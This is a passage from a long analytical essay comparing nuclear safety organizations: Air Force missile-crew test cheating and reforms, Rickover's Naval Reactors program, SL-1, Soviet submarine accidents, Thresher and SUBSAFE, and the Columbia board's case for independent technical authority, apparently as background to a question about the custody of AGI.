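The reviewers found similar attitudes in the Navy's nuclear forces. A missile maintenance site at Bangor, Washington, had recorded 100 outside inspections in a year and was in its fifth straight week of them when the reviewers arrived. Sailors who ran reactors said that examiners adjusted their tests to produce a particular average grade, because outsiders would complain that the tests were too easy if too many people passed. Studying harder could therefore lead to harder tests on less useful material. The Air Force's nuclear units had similar complaints,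 so the problem was not limited to one service or one group of missile officers.

### Hierarchy, nuclear stakes and outside criticism

Military hierarchy helped spread the demand for perfection. A commander could lose his job over a failed inspection, so he had a reason to pressure the officers below him, and they had a reason to pass that pressure on. The missile squadrons also had very few majors, which left a wide gap between the lieutenant colonels in command and the lieutenants and captains on the crews. Holmes found that crew members had become loyal to each other instead of to their leaders.

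But Air Force pilots work under the same system of rank, and their units treat tests quite differently. Wilson said flight crews in most units receive a file of possible questions in advance and take tests on them every quarter. Pilots' careers depend much more on experience. A B-52 copilot, for example, needs at least 600 flying hours to become an aircraft commander. Missile officers advanced by spending less time on watch, so the quickest way to move up was to do well on tests and become an instructor. Fujii-Takamoto found nothing unusual in the missile force's hierarchy that would explain the cheating. Rank may have made the pressure harder to resist, but it does not explain why missile officers faced so much more of it.

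The stakes of nuclear work are a better explanation, but only a partial one. They would help explain why nuclear units in both services had similar problems. But they justify very high standards only for tasks where a mistake could do serious harm, and they do not explain why an inspector would measure a sticker. Even on watch, safety did not depend on any one officer being perfect. Wilson called the drive to eliminate all human error unrealistic, because the missile system relies on redundant equipment, standard procedures and teamwork to catch mistakes.

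Welch and Harvey thought that leaders demanded perfection in everything "primarily to reduce the risk of external criticism." This explains the stickers, since any recorded error, however harmless, can embarrass a commander. It also fits the timing, since the reviewers saw the inspection culture growing faster in the Air Force after the incidents of 2007 and 2008. Michael Morgan, a senior official at Global Strike Command, told Lowther that those incidents had led to exceptionally difficult inspections, whose results were "being published openly."

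The problem may be older. A reader who said he had been a launch officer from 1973 to 1977 commented under Lowther's article that crews in his day talked about "Management By Fear." That is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that publicity after 2007 may have worsened an existing habit.

Lowther and Fujii-Takamoto emphasize neglect more. After the Cold War, the Air Force cut the missile force's staff and budget but still expected its crews to stand watch every hour of the year. Some of the trucks that took them to the launch control centers had been driven more than 200,000 miles. Four officers had once planned future missile systems, but by 2015 that work was an extra duty for one major. Crews could see that the Air Force did not value their work highly, even though it demanded perfection. Lowther argued that the Air Force had responded to mistakes with stricter inspections when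 the units needed people and money.

Neglect and fear of criticism probably reinforced each other. A unit with too few experienced people will make more mistakes, and if each mistake brings another inspection, they will have even less time to do the work well. On this account, the nuclear mission attracts the scrutiny and commanders pass the pressure down. None of the reviewers could fully separate these causes, since they relied mostly on interviews and their own experience. But the contrast with flight crews suggests that military rank alone does not produce a zero-defect standard.

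### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force soon stopped recording monthly test scores and graded the tests only as pass or fail. It later replaced the tests with an extra simulator session in which crews could make mistakes without losing their right to stand watch. Crew commanders began to take more responsibility for training their deputies, and instructors returned to the squadrons. Under a new career plan, officers would spend three years standing watch and then three as instructors or evaluators, which made experience on watch a larger part of an instructor's qualifications.

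Many other changes came from the Force Improvement Program, which Wilson launched in February 2014 and modeled on a Navy program. He assigned 69 people to find problems, most of them from the missile wings, along with some submariners and bomber crew members. They interviewed 835 people, collected nearly 2,000 surveys and made more than 300 recommendations. The program was meant to let people who did the work tell Wilson what was wrong without going through every level of command. It did not investigate the cheating.

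A year later, the Air Force had carried out or started on 98 percent of the recommendations, according to Lowther. It had moved $160 million to the missile force, bought 95 trucks, and obtained funding for 1,102 more posts in Global Strike Command. Lowther revisited all three missile wings, interviewed more than 50 people, and found a "stark contrast" with his first visit. However, the 98 percent figure includes work that had only just begun, and it measures what headquarters did rather than whether officers had become more willing to report mistakes.

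Some experienced missile officers told Lowther they were worried that the next commander would move the money and people elsewhere. They had good reason to worry, because earlier reforms had not lasted. In 2013, the Defense Science Board wrote that it and its predecessor had seen several attempts to reform the personnel reliability program over more than 15 years, and that each brought a brief improvement before the focus returned to record-keeping. In 2016, Fujii-Takamoto was still urging the Air Force to find a way to sustain reforms when its leaders changed.

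An accident at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming was a small test of the new approach. On 16 May 2014, a maintenance team was trying to fix a Minuteman III when the team leader took a step that was not in the manual. The mistake caused about $1.8 million of damage to the missile but injured nobody. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the Air Force suspended the team's certification, retrained all three airmen and returned them to duty. Welch and Harvey recommended something similar a few weeks later, writing that commanders should prefer correcting errors to punishing them.

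The maintenance team was able to return to work after its expensive mistake, but the Air Force did not share the full account with the public. Although a spokesman had promised to release the investigation report, the Air Force rejected a request for it in March 2015, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force*.

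## How Naval Reactors works, and the case for military custody

Naval Reactors requires written reports on events far less serious than damage to a missile. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports that had come from the program's nine land-based reactors since they began operating. Typical reports described blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes.

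NASA and the U.S. Navy's *NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange (NNBE) Volume II* (2003) recounts the audit in a long description of how the program works. NASA engineers met Naval Reactors officials several times in 2002 and 2003 to look for ideas they could use in human spaceflight. One of those officials helped write the description and vouched for its accuracy, so it is a good guide to what the rules require but a weaker one to how often people follow them.

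### One director in two departments

Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled nuclear technology. According to Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, he used the two posts as leverage. If either organization refused him something, he could say it was a priority for the other.

Rickover gave Congress a more principled reason in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, a civilian power plant. He said that safety would suffer if one person were responsible for reactors in the Navy and another in the commission, or if separate admirals ran construction, training and repair. Both reasons could be true, since an official with two employers is harder for either to overrule.

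President Ronald Reagan preserved the arrangement in 1982, the year Rickover retired. Executive Order 12344, as published by the Reagan Library (1982), puts one director in charge of the program in both departments, from the first research on a plant to its disposal. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, and has direct access to the civilian Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy.

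The director's term is eight years, which NASA and the Navy described as the longest set by charter for any military post. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can end it early only if both agree, so a navy secretary frustrated at being told that a ship was not ready could not remove the director alone.

The order requires the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director may be a civilian or an active or retired naval officer. An officer who gets the job is nominated for the rank of admiral. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, list Admiral W. J. Houston as director.

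The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), which Congress added in December 2025 to replace an older section, keeps the order in force "until changed by law." A president who wanted to divide the job would therefore need Congress to agree.

Naval Reactors has a small headquarters for an office with so much authority. In 2003 it had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 worked in its field offices. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director, and there were usually no more than two technical levels below them.

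### Choosing and training the crews

Rickover told Congress that he could not rely on the Navy's normal procedures to supply the right people. Officers who applied needed a college degree with enough mathematics and science. Several of his senior staff interviewed each candidate before he interviewed the candidate himself.

Many senior naval officers wanted Rickover to drop the interviews and accept anyone who met an academic standard and passed the course. He refused, saying that college grades had become less meaningful and that an interview could keep the Navy from spending money to train people who would fail. He also believed that some people who could pass every examination were unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea.

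Rickover's interviews became notorious. Williams writes that he detested answers meant to please him and seated candidates in a chair with shortened front legs, so that they slid forward as he questioned them. Yang tells of a candidate who said he liked hiking. Rickover promised to hire him if he brought proof by the next morning that he had climbed a nearby "Goat Mountain." The man found it in the goat enclosure at a zoo, climbed it and got the job. It is hard to say whether such tests chose better officers, because the people Rickover rejected never ran a naval reactor.

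His successors continued the interviews. In 2003 the director still interviewed every officer who applied to operate reactors and every engineer who applied to work at headquarters. Headquarters engineers committed to five years, after which the best could stay as naval officers or civilians.

Enlisted sailors had to be high school graduates who had passed algebra and scored well on aptitude tests. The program rejected anyone who had committed a serious offense. It also permanently barred operators who used illegal drugs after joining the service, however well they behaved afterward.

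In 1979, operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. They spent six months studying theory at a school in Florida and then moved to a prototype, a working reactor plant on land. There they learned to run the plant under normal conditions and to handle "casualties," the Navy's word for equipment failures and emergencies. Rickover's staff approved the school's curriculum. He wanted the engineers who designed the plants to be involved in the teaching, and he did not want anyone who misunderstood the program's goals to lower the standards.

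Operators qualified again on board their ship, and by 2003 they had to requalify every two years. Most ships also gave written examinations at least once a month. Once a year, an examining board came aboard for two or three days to test the engineering department, interview sailors and watch them handle simulated emergencies. The board reported to the ship's superiors and to Naval Reactors at the same time, so the fleet did not control which findings reached Naval Reactors.

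All this testing resembles the exams that missile officers at Malmstrom cheated on, and sailors at the Charleston training site cheated too. One difference is that reactor operators had to show their skill on a working plant as well as in written exams.

### Designing for mistakes

Williams attributes the program's record to Rickover's perfectionism, but Rickover did not expect perfection from people or machines. He told Congress that mistakes would "inevitably occur" even if everyone followed his methods, so his engineers tried to design plants that could tolerate them.

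Naval Reactors designed its plants for the worst credible circumstances rather than average ones. It cooled the reactors with ordinary purified water because industry had long experience with it. It duplicated equipment so that one failure would neither shut a plant down nor damage the reactor. It also made the plants stable enough to handle expected changes in power without immediate action by the operator, so a sailor who makes a mistake has time to notice it and others have time to help.

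These margins take up space and add weight, and Rickover was often under pressure to reduce them. He told Congress that removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would make it only 2 percent lighter, but would raise the crew's radiation exposure to ten times its current level. He had refused to do it. He had also reviewed many proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors, and thought they all sacrificed sound engineering for better performance on paper.

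The designers also limited the number of alarms. In a naval plant, an alarm sounds only for a condition that needs a response, and crews do not routinely operate with uncleared alarms. If an unexpected alarm will not clear, the crew must tell the captain.

### Headquarters staff at the shipyards and laboratories

Contractors run the program's two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, which do no unrelated work. The contractors receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so a laboratory manager cannot earn the company more money by finishing a design early.

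Naval Reactors also keeps its own staff on site. In 2003 it had about 70 at each laboratory and 6 to 20 at each shipyard. At the yards they usually arrived unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts, and could stop an unsafe operation. For less urgent problems they wrote a deficiency report, and the manager had a week to respond with a correction. The head of each field office wrote to the director every two weeks and spoke to him privately at least as often.

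Rickover worried that his representatives would become too friendly with the people they were watching. In *Rickover's Lessons*, Yang quotes Rickover's instructions to one representative. He was not to have dinner with the contractor's staff, and their wives and dogs were not to become friends.

Every two years, about 20 senior people from headquarters evaluated each nuclear shipyard and training site. Before they came, the site had to write an honest assessment of its own weaknesses. The evaluators then criticized the site for any problem its assessment had missed. This gave managers a reason to admit problems early, which officers in the missile force had lacked.

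### Following a slow valve to headquarters

Suppose the crew and shipyard are testing the reactor plant of a new submarine that is nearly ready for sea. A sailor on watch notices that a valve in a cooling system takes several seconds longer to close than the procedure allows. Nothing has leaked, and a second valve could do the same job.

The sailor tells the engineering officer of the watch, who is in charge of operating the plant at the time. The officer must promptly put the plant in a safe condition and inform the shipyard's test engineer. If the fault could make the plant unsafe, the test engineer must stop the test. The people monitoring the test for Naval Reactors and the design laboratory can also stop it. Representatives of the shipyard, the crew, the laboratory and Naval Reactors must then all agree on what to do. They cannot use the second valve as a reason to postpone the repair,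 because the designers counted on having both.

Everyone involved soon meets for what the program calls a critique, to establish what happened and agree on short-term corrections. Under the rules, their job is to find facts rather than assign blame. They might learn, for example, that a supplier had machined a part badly and that two earlier watches had recorded the slow closing without mentioning it. For the most significant events, senior managers usually hold a separate meeting about root causes and lasting corrections.

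The more serious a problem is, the higher it is reported. The crew or shipyard handles minor deficiencies, although outside examiners later read the critiques. Near misses typically get a formal management review. If a problem counts as an incident, the commanding officer must write a report that goes directly to the director.

If the slow valve counts as an incident, the report must sort its causes into procedures, material, personnel and design, and can list more than one. Here the badly machined part is a material cause, and the earlier watches' failure to report the problem is a personnel cause. The report must also propose a way to prevent a repeat. Headquarters engineers review the report, and other parts of the program receive it so they can check their own valves.

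If the laboratory wants to change the valve's design, its engineers send a written recommendation to headquarters. They are not allowed to ask headquarters in advance what answer it wants, and they must include any dissenting opinions. The headquarters engineer responsible for the valve writes a reply and circulates it to colleagues whose work it affects, such as specialists in fluid systems and materials. A pink copy goes to the director at the same time, and he can put the reply on hold.

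Each colleague who has to approve the letter must be satisfied with it. If they cannot settle a disagreement, those who object write a dissent, and the director hears the arguments. The reactor safety section takes part as an equal, without a veto, because the program wants every engineer to feel responsible for safety. The laboratories and shipyards are expected to raise technical objections even after the director decides. Someone must later check that the correction worked.

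The director can hear about the same problem from several people, so the system does not depend on one person's honesty. The field office and the laboratory write to him separately. Captains of ships in service also write to him, every month during maintenance and every quarter while operating. A captain who left out a known problem would risk the director learning about it from someone else.

A crew that hides a fault is less likely to be caught at sea, where they may be the only people who know about it until the ship returns or the examiners come aboard. A sailor who sees a valve close slowly and records the normal time runs even less risk. Rules about reporting incidents do little good if nobody on watch admits that an incident happened.

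### The case for military custody

Naval Reactors is probably the best evidence that a military organization can look after dangerous technology. Its supporters can point first to its discipline. Operators must follow written procedures strictly, and if conditions do not match the procedure, they must stop work until engineers have revised it. The Navy can enforce this with military law and remove operators whose conduct suggests they are unreliable. It can also reassign students who fail the nuclear course to conventional ships, so instructors do not have to pass weak students to keep them useful to the Navy.

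The crew live beside the same reactor plant for two or three years, so they are still exposed to its dangers when a shift ends. A new ship's crew arrives years before its reactor first runs. Crews therefore have strong personal reasons, as well as orders, to care whether a valve closes properly.

Of the arguments in this case, Rickover cared most about clear responsibility. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article from a magazine for federal managers, in which Rickover complained that the government divided programs among offices and committees until nobody was responsible for the whole. No commander at Minot had formally accepted custody of the warheads, but at Naval Reactors the law makes one named person responsible for the whole program and gives that person the authority to run it.

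Long tenure strengthens this responsibility, because a director who serves for eight years will probably still be there when a poor decision causes trouble. In 1979 about a quarter of Rickover's headquarters engineers had been in the program for more than 20 years. Engineers with that much experience can remember why their predecessors rejected a design, and the program's written records help their successors find out.

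The program is also free of some commercial pressures, since it has no shareholders and does not lose sales when it shuts down a reactor. Rickover said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay. He contrasted this with companies that promised too much in "the fervor of winning contracts." This part of the record could especially appeal to a government that feared a race between private companies to build AGI.

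Safety and military usefulness also overlap more than in many other jobs, so even a commander who cares only about fighting has good reason to want a reliable reactor. A power company can draw electricity from the grid when a reactor fails, but a submarine depends on its own plant. Rickover wanted a warship that could "perform its mission, and return," and he pointed out that naval plants must withstand greater shocks than civilian plants face from earthquakes.

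Some of these advantages aren't specific to the military. A civilian agency could also avoid the pressure to make a profit and offer fixed-fee contracts and long terms. The overlap between safety and usefulness comes from putting a reactor in a submarine, and it might be much weaker for a technology whose risks fall mostly on people far from its operators. Discipline and life aboard ship are more distinctively military, but the Air Force mishandled nuclear weapons even though it had plenty of discipline.

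Rickover did not think reactors had to be in military hands. When a senator asked him whether civilian reactors could be operated safely, he answered, "Absolutely, sir," according to Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress*. While he ran the naval program, he was also responsible for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

### Rickover against the Navy

Rickover built much of the program by resisting the Navy, which it belonged to. He told Congress that making one person responsible for an entire program was unique within the Department of Defense. He said that Congress and the civilian nuclear agencies had fully supported him for more than 30 years, but that the Navy and the Department of Defense had not consistently done so. Williams, who admires Rickover, writes that he was "widely despised within the Navy."

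Rickover had little respect for rank as a guide to technical judgment. Yang writes that people in Rickover's office held ranks because the Navy's personnel system required them, but rank did not determine who reported to whom. Anyone could challenge anyone else on a technical question, including Rickover. He preferred to turn good engineers into managers, and he mocked the idea that someone trained only in management could run any program.

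Rickover's view of careers also conflicted with the military custom of routinely moving officers from one post to another. In the magazine article, he argued that people should feel they own their jobs and will stay in them indefinitely. He thought an officer who treats a post as a step to the next one will neglect problems that take years to appear. He told Congress that he had to plan for high turnover, inexperienced sailors and the Navy's "antiquated" training methods. The eight-year term in the executive order protects the director from routine rotation, but most of the officers and sailors who run the plants still move on after a few years.

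Rickover demanded bad news from people well below him. He required regular reports from key people throughout the program, describing "in plain English" their problems, what they were doing about them and what help they needed from him. Every night he took home the pink copies of his staff's letters and drafts. When his officers objected that they could not keep track of every draft, he told them it was their job to know more about their own work than he did. Because he saw the drafts, bad news could easily reach him before an officer had a chance to soften it.

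Rickover wanted people to care about a project as if it were their own, but he saw that someone who has spent years on one can become possessive and hope that it will work out despite the evidence. He therefore wanted an independent person to check the work, and he insisted that managers "face the facts" even when this meant making expensive changes or abandoning the project.

His successors tried to make disagreement routine. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions before an important decision. Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory had taught more than 5,000 people in the program about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Instructors used the accident to teach managers to seek out minority opinions.

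It is less clear how people felt about taking bad news to Rickover. He was harsh and often frightening, and junior officers had good reasons to avoid his attention. His defenders can reply that he made silence risky too, because he was likely to learn of a problem from someone else. This may have worked well for a problem that several people could see, such as a faulty valve, but it would have helped less with a doubt that only one engineer had.

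The program also depends heavily on its director, who decides disputes between engineers and sets and enforces the safety standards. In 2003, the only outside reviewers of reactor safety were the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisers, who examined new designs. If the director was wrong and would not listen, a dissenting engineer could not appeal to anyone higher inside the program, although the director still answered to superiors in both departments. Rickover's insistence on one responsible person made it easier to act on bad news, but it also made the choice of that person very important.

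Rickover warned against copying only the convenient parts of his program. An admiral whose conventional ships were having serious engineering problems asked him for the procedure Naval Reactors used to identify faulty equipment, but it did not solve the ships' problems. Rickover told Congress that each element of his program depended on the others. If he was right, the naval record alone cannot show how much of the program's success came from military discipline, because the same crews also had carefully chosen officers, forgiving designs and a director who read their reports.

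## The view that organizational design matters more than rank

Rickover built a program inside the Navy in which rank did not settle technical arguments. This suggests that how an organization divides authority could matter more than whether its people are military or civilian. Supporters of this view point to military programs with similar ranks but very different safety records, and to civilian organizations that have failed in the same ways as military ones. They conclude that rank does not decide how safe a program is, and add that the safer programs gave technical authority to someone who was not responsible for the schedule.

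The two premises show at most that military command is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. Both could be true even if rank made every program somewhat more dangerous. The claim about technical authority needs separate evidence.

### SL-1: a military crew and civilian owners

In the 1950s the Army wanted small reactors to replace the diesel fuel it shipped to Arctic radar stations. The Atomic Energy Commission had a prototype called SL-1 built in Idaho and hired a company, Combustion Engineering, to run it. Soldiers, sailors and airmen operated the plant in shifts.

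On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were alone at the SL-1 reactor after a holiday shutdown, reconnecting the central control rod to its drive. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pulling one out speeds up the nuclear reaction. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024), the men had to lift the rod about three inches by hand. It apparently rose much farther. Within four milliseconds the reactor released enough heat to turn the surrounding water to steam, and the blast threw the vessel nine feet into the air and killed all three men.

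Investigators never established why the rod moved. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), they calculated that it must have risen more than about 20 inches, and thought the least implausible explanation was that it had stuck, then come free while someone was pulling hard. Control rods had stuck at SL-1 many times, and strips of neutron-absorbing boron in the core were deteriorating. The design also left little margin for error, since the central rod alone could start the reactor, according to HistoryNet.

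The investigators wrote that a prudent operator would have stopped running the reactor until someone had analyzed these defects. But nobody independent of the operators routinely checked their work. The plant's safety committee consisted of the contractor's staff and did not regularly review operations. Officials from the commission's Idaho office visited, but did not inspect nuclear safety. Combustion Engineering had suggested putting its supervisors on more shifts. The Idaho office and the Army Reactors office opposed this for routine work, because one purpose of the project was to see how the plant ran with only military personnel.

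The SL-1 investigators specifically absolved the military crew as a group. They placed immediate responsibility on the contractor and some on the commission. Although people often call SL-1 an Army accident, it reflects at least as badly on civilian management as on military command.

The Army's nuclear power program is a useful comparison with Naval Reactors. In both programs, military crews worked with reactors that the Atomic Energy Commission controlled. The Army Reactors office also had a dual role similar to Rickover's, as a branch of the commission that also answered to the Army's chief of engineers. However, its deputy head testified that it had no authority in its own name to direct operations. Rickover had that authority, which fits the view that organizational design made the difference. But Rickover's operators also had more training. Investigators of the SL-1 accident found that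 the reactor's Army crew could handle routine shifts but did not know reactor physics and nuclear safety as well as a normal plant's operators.

Five months after the accident, a member of the commission told Congress that independent groups should periodically appraise every reactor, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024). A supervisor at another Idaho reactor recalled that, with the extra checking, two-page procedures grew into thick books and some reactors did not restart for two years.

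### The Soviet navy's reactors

The Soviet navy also put reactors in submarines, under officers with ranks much like those in the US Navy. On 4 July 1961, the cooling system of the missile submarine K-19 leaked in the North Atlantic. According to Robertson's *Beyond Chernobyl*, welders had damaged a coolant pipe during construction, and the builders had not fitted a backup cooling system. Crew members went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight men died of radiation exposure within weeks.

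In August 1985, workers at a shipyard near Vladivostok finished refueling a reactor on the submarine K-431 and found that its lid did not seal. They lifted the lid again and pulled the control rods up with it. The reactor exploded and killed ten men. As at SL-1, the reactor was shut down for maintenance when someone raised the rods too far. The Soviet navy had already had two accidents in 1965 while refueling another submarine, K-11. The people lifting that reactor's lid had ignored their instructions, and their superiors decided to continue after the first accident.

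The total number of reactor accidents aboard Soviet submarines is uncertain. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) counts at least 15 submarines that had them. Bellona, an environmental group that campaigns on Russian nuclear safety, compiled the count from open sources. According to Bellona, when it asked the Russian navy, the navy's commander admitted only to K-19.

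These accidents are strong evidence that military discipline alone does not make reactors safe. They are much weaker evidence about technical authority, because the Soviet program also differed from the American one in industry, budgets and political pressures. Secrecy may also have done harm if it kept the crews and shipyards of the 1980s from learning what had gone wrong in the 1960s.

### Thresher and SUBSAFE

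The US Navy is a better comparison because it changed its organization but kept its ranks. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board.

Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's account of the Thresher accident. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those joints were substandard, which implied that the whole submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion.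 The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

Bruce Rule, who analyzed underwater sound for the Navy, disputed the order of events. He argued from recordings by undersea listening stations that an electrical failure shut down the reactor first, and that the sea came in only when the hull collapsed.

In both accounts, the crew lost the reactor's power when they needed it to drive the submarine upward. The accounts have different implications for organizational design because Naval Reactors was responsible for the reactor, while the Navy had no comparable safety program for seawater pipes and ballast systems. If the Navy is right, the trouble began in the part of the submarine with weaker oversight. If Rule is right, it began with the electrical supply to the reactor plant, and a shutdown that kept the reactor safe helped sink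 the submarine.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program to certify that a submarine can keep water out and can surface if water gets in. Fires, weapons and reactors come under other programs. Sullivan described three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's shipbuilding and maintenance headquarters, that share authority over certification:

- The program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and performance, and must make sure that the work meets SUBSAFE requirements.
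- The technical authority sets those requirements and decides whether to allow an exception. Its engineers hold formal warrants for their own subjects and answer for their decisions.
- The submarine safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits the shipyards, the fleet and headquarters itself.

If a shipyard cannot find the test record for a weld in a seawater pipe, the program manager cannot save a week by accepting the welder's word, because SUBSAFE requires written evidence even when the work was good. The yard can test the weld again, or the manager can ask the technical authority for an exception. The safety office checks that the yard has followed the rules.

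Before the submarine goes to sea, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Any of the three offices can stop the process until they have resolved a problem. The Navy calls this a "separation of powers" in slides published by the National Academies. All three offices belong to the same military command, so the Navy made them independent of each other without giving the work to civilians.

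The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the 40 years after it created SUBSAFE, it lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan was in charge of the program's technical requirements, so he had an interest in its reputation. Submarines also improved over those decades for other reasons. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the design view, because the Navy's ranks and military law stayed much the same and so cannot explain the drop in losses.

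### What the Columbia board compared

The second premise, that civilians fail in the same ways, depends heavily on the example of NASA. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one organization, the shuttle program, controlled the schedule, the costs, the technical requirements and the exceptions to them. The program also paid for much of the safety staff that was supposed to oversee it. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, a single official had safety duties for the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own activities.

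NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Waivers are sometimes reasonable, because engineers cannot always redesign a part, but the people who approved these also had to keep the shuttle flying.

NASA's case closely parallels the Air Force's before the Minot flight. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had grown used to it, much as bomber crews had grown used to missing placards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance." Outside reviewers had also warned NASA repeatedly. The commission on the 1986 Challenger accident asked for an independent safety office, and NASA created one at headquarters. In 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of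 their money from the activities they oversaw. A 1999 review found that safety staff were still not independent enough.

NASA also had trouble getting bad news to its managers. Engineers in Texas and Virginia exchanged worried emails about the foam strike on Columbia, but the emails never reached the managers running the mission. The board wrote that the engineers in Texas were separated from the decision "by distance and rank." NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) cites Vaughan's view that "allegiance to hierarchy" was part of the agency's culture. A civilian organization can therefore have a steep hierarchy. This supports the claim that military status is not decisive, but hierarchy may still do harm wherever it occurs.

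The board contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. It reported that 2.9 percent of launches involving Aerospace failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The comparison is rough because the rockets may have differed in other ways. Still, the Air Force accepted outside technical checks on its rockets, and a few years later its bomber force moved six warheads without needing independent approval for the load.

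The board recommended that NASA create a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the shuttle's technical standards, be the only office able to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA already had safety officials who attended meetings and signed forms, but the board wanted people who could do their own analysis and refuse permission.

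The board drew on two theories of accidents to make its case. According to high-reliability theory, an organization with the right design and management can run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. According to normal accident theory, some accidents are to be expected in complex systems however well people run them. The board found the first theory extremely useful as a description of the culture NASA needed. It took from the second a warning that extra layers of protection add complexity, which can itself cause failures. A technical authority is one more layer, so it could make a program less safe if it left people unsure who was responsible.

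### Four programs compared

Testing the design view also requires a civilian program with independent technical checks, and US commercial nuclear power is the usual candidate. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant, and INPO reports the results to the company's chief executive. INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, so the industry's independent technical authority is divided between the two.

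| | With independent technical authority | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | Naval Reactors: no reactor accident, by its own count | Air Force bomber force in 2007: six warheads flown by mistake |
| **Civilian** | US commercial nuclear power after INPO's founding: no core meltdown, but a serious near miss in 2002 | NASA's shuttle program: Challenger and Columbia lost, 14 people killed |

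The near miss happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator had let the company postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner. Inspectors from both the regulator and INPO had visited the plant for years while the lid corroded.

As the design view predicts, the two programs without independent authority, the bomber force and NASA, have worse records than the two with it, Naval Reactors and the nuclear power companies' plants. Each pair includes one military and one civilian program. But with only one program for each combination, many other explanations fit equally well. For example, Naval Reactors and the power plants each had one main job, which Welch thought helped to preserve careful habits, while the bomber force had wars to fight and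 NASA had a space station to build.

The outcomes are not equivalent either, because the table includes the bomber force for a breach of procedure and NASA for 14 deaths. If breaches counted in every box, the table would also have to include the cheating at Charleston and the retaliation at Millstone.

Deciding which column an organization belongs in also requires judgment. The bomber force had inspectors from outside its wings, and NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate for each launch. They belong in the right-hand column only if independence means having the power, money and expertise to stop the work. That definition is sensible, but it can become circular if people decide after an accident that the technical authority was never truly independent. The Columbia board's recommendations help avoid this because they address who pays the technical staff and who grants exceptions,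 which anyone can check before an accident.

### Why the comparison may mislead

The Columbia board chose its three model organizations because they had succeeded, and it was studying NASA because a shuttle had crashed. This is a poor way to find out whether technical authority prevents accidents. Organizations that had a strong technical authority and failed anyway would not have been on the list, so technical authority may look more protective than it is. A fairer test would count accidents across every hazardous program that had one.

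Budgets and recruits could explain part of the difference. The board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure, while NASA had cut its staff and given much of its safety work to contractors. Naval Reactors could also select its officers and engineers unusually carefully. Defenders of the design view can reply that an independent office is better able to protect its budget and insist on good people. But a program that copied the division of authority without the money would probably benefit much less from it. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE's headquarters had gained only 300 engineers after hiring more than 1,000, and that he still worried about having enough.

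The technologies differ as well. A shuttle had to survive launch and reentry with very small safety margins, while Rickover could add shielding and backup equipment. NASA might have lost shuttles even with an excellent technical authority, though perhaps fewer.

People from Naval Reactors were careful about offering their program as a model. In a transcript published by the Department of Energy, a speaker from the program warned that its lessons might not transfer because other organizations had different missions, cultures, leadership and experience. According to SpaceRef, Admiral Bowman, then the program's director, testified after the Columbia accident that he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA, though he thought others might draw useful conclusions from his program.

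Leadership may be the hardest of these to copy, because a technical authority has to use its power against people who want a ship or spacecraft to leave on time. Rickover was willing to do that for decades. An official with the same legal powers but less determination might approve one exception after another. Several of the successes may also owe something to Rickover himself. SUBSAFE took some of its philosophy from Naval Reactors, and INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine under Rickover's program.

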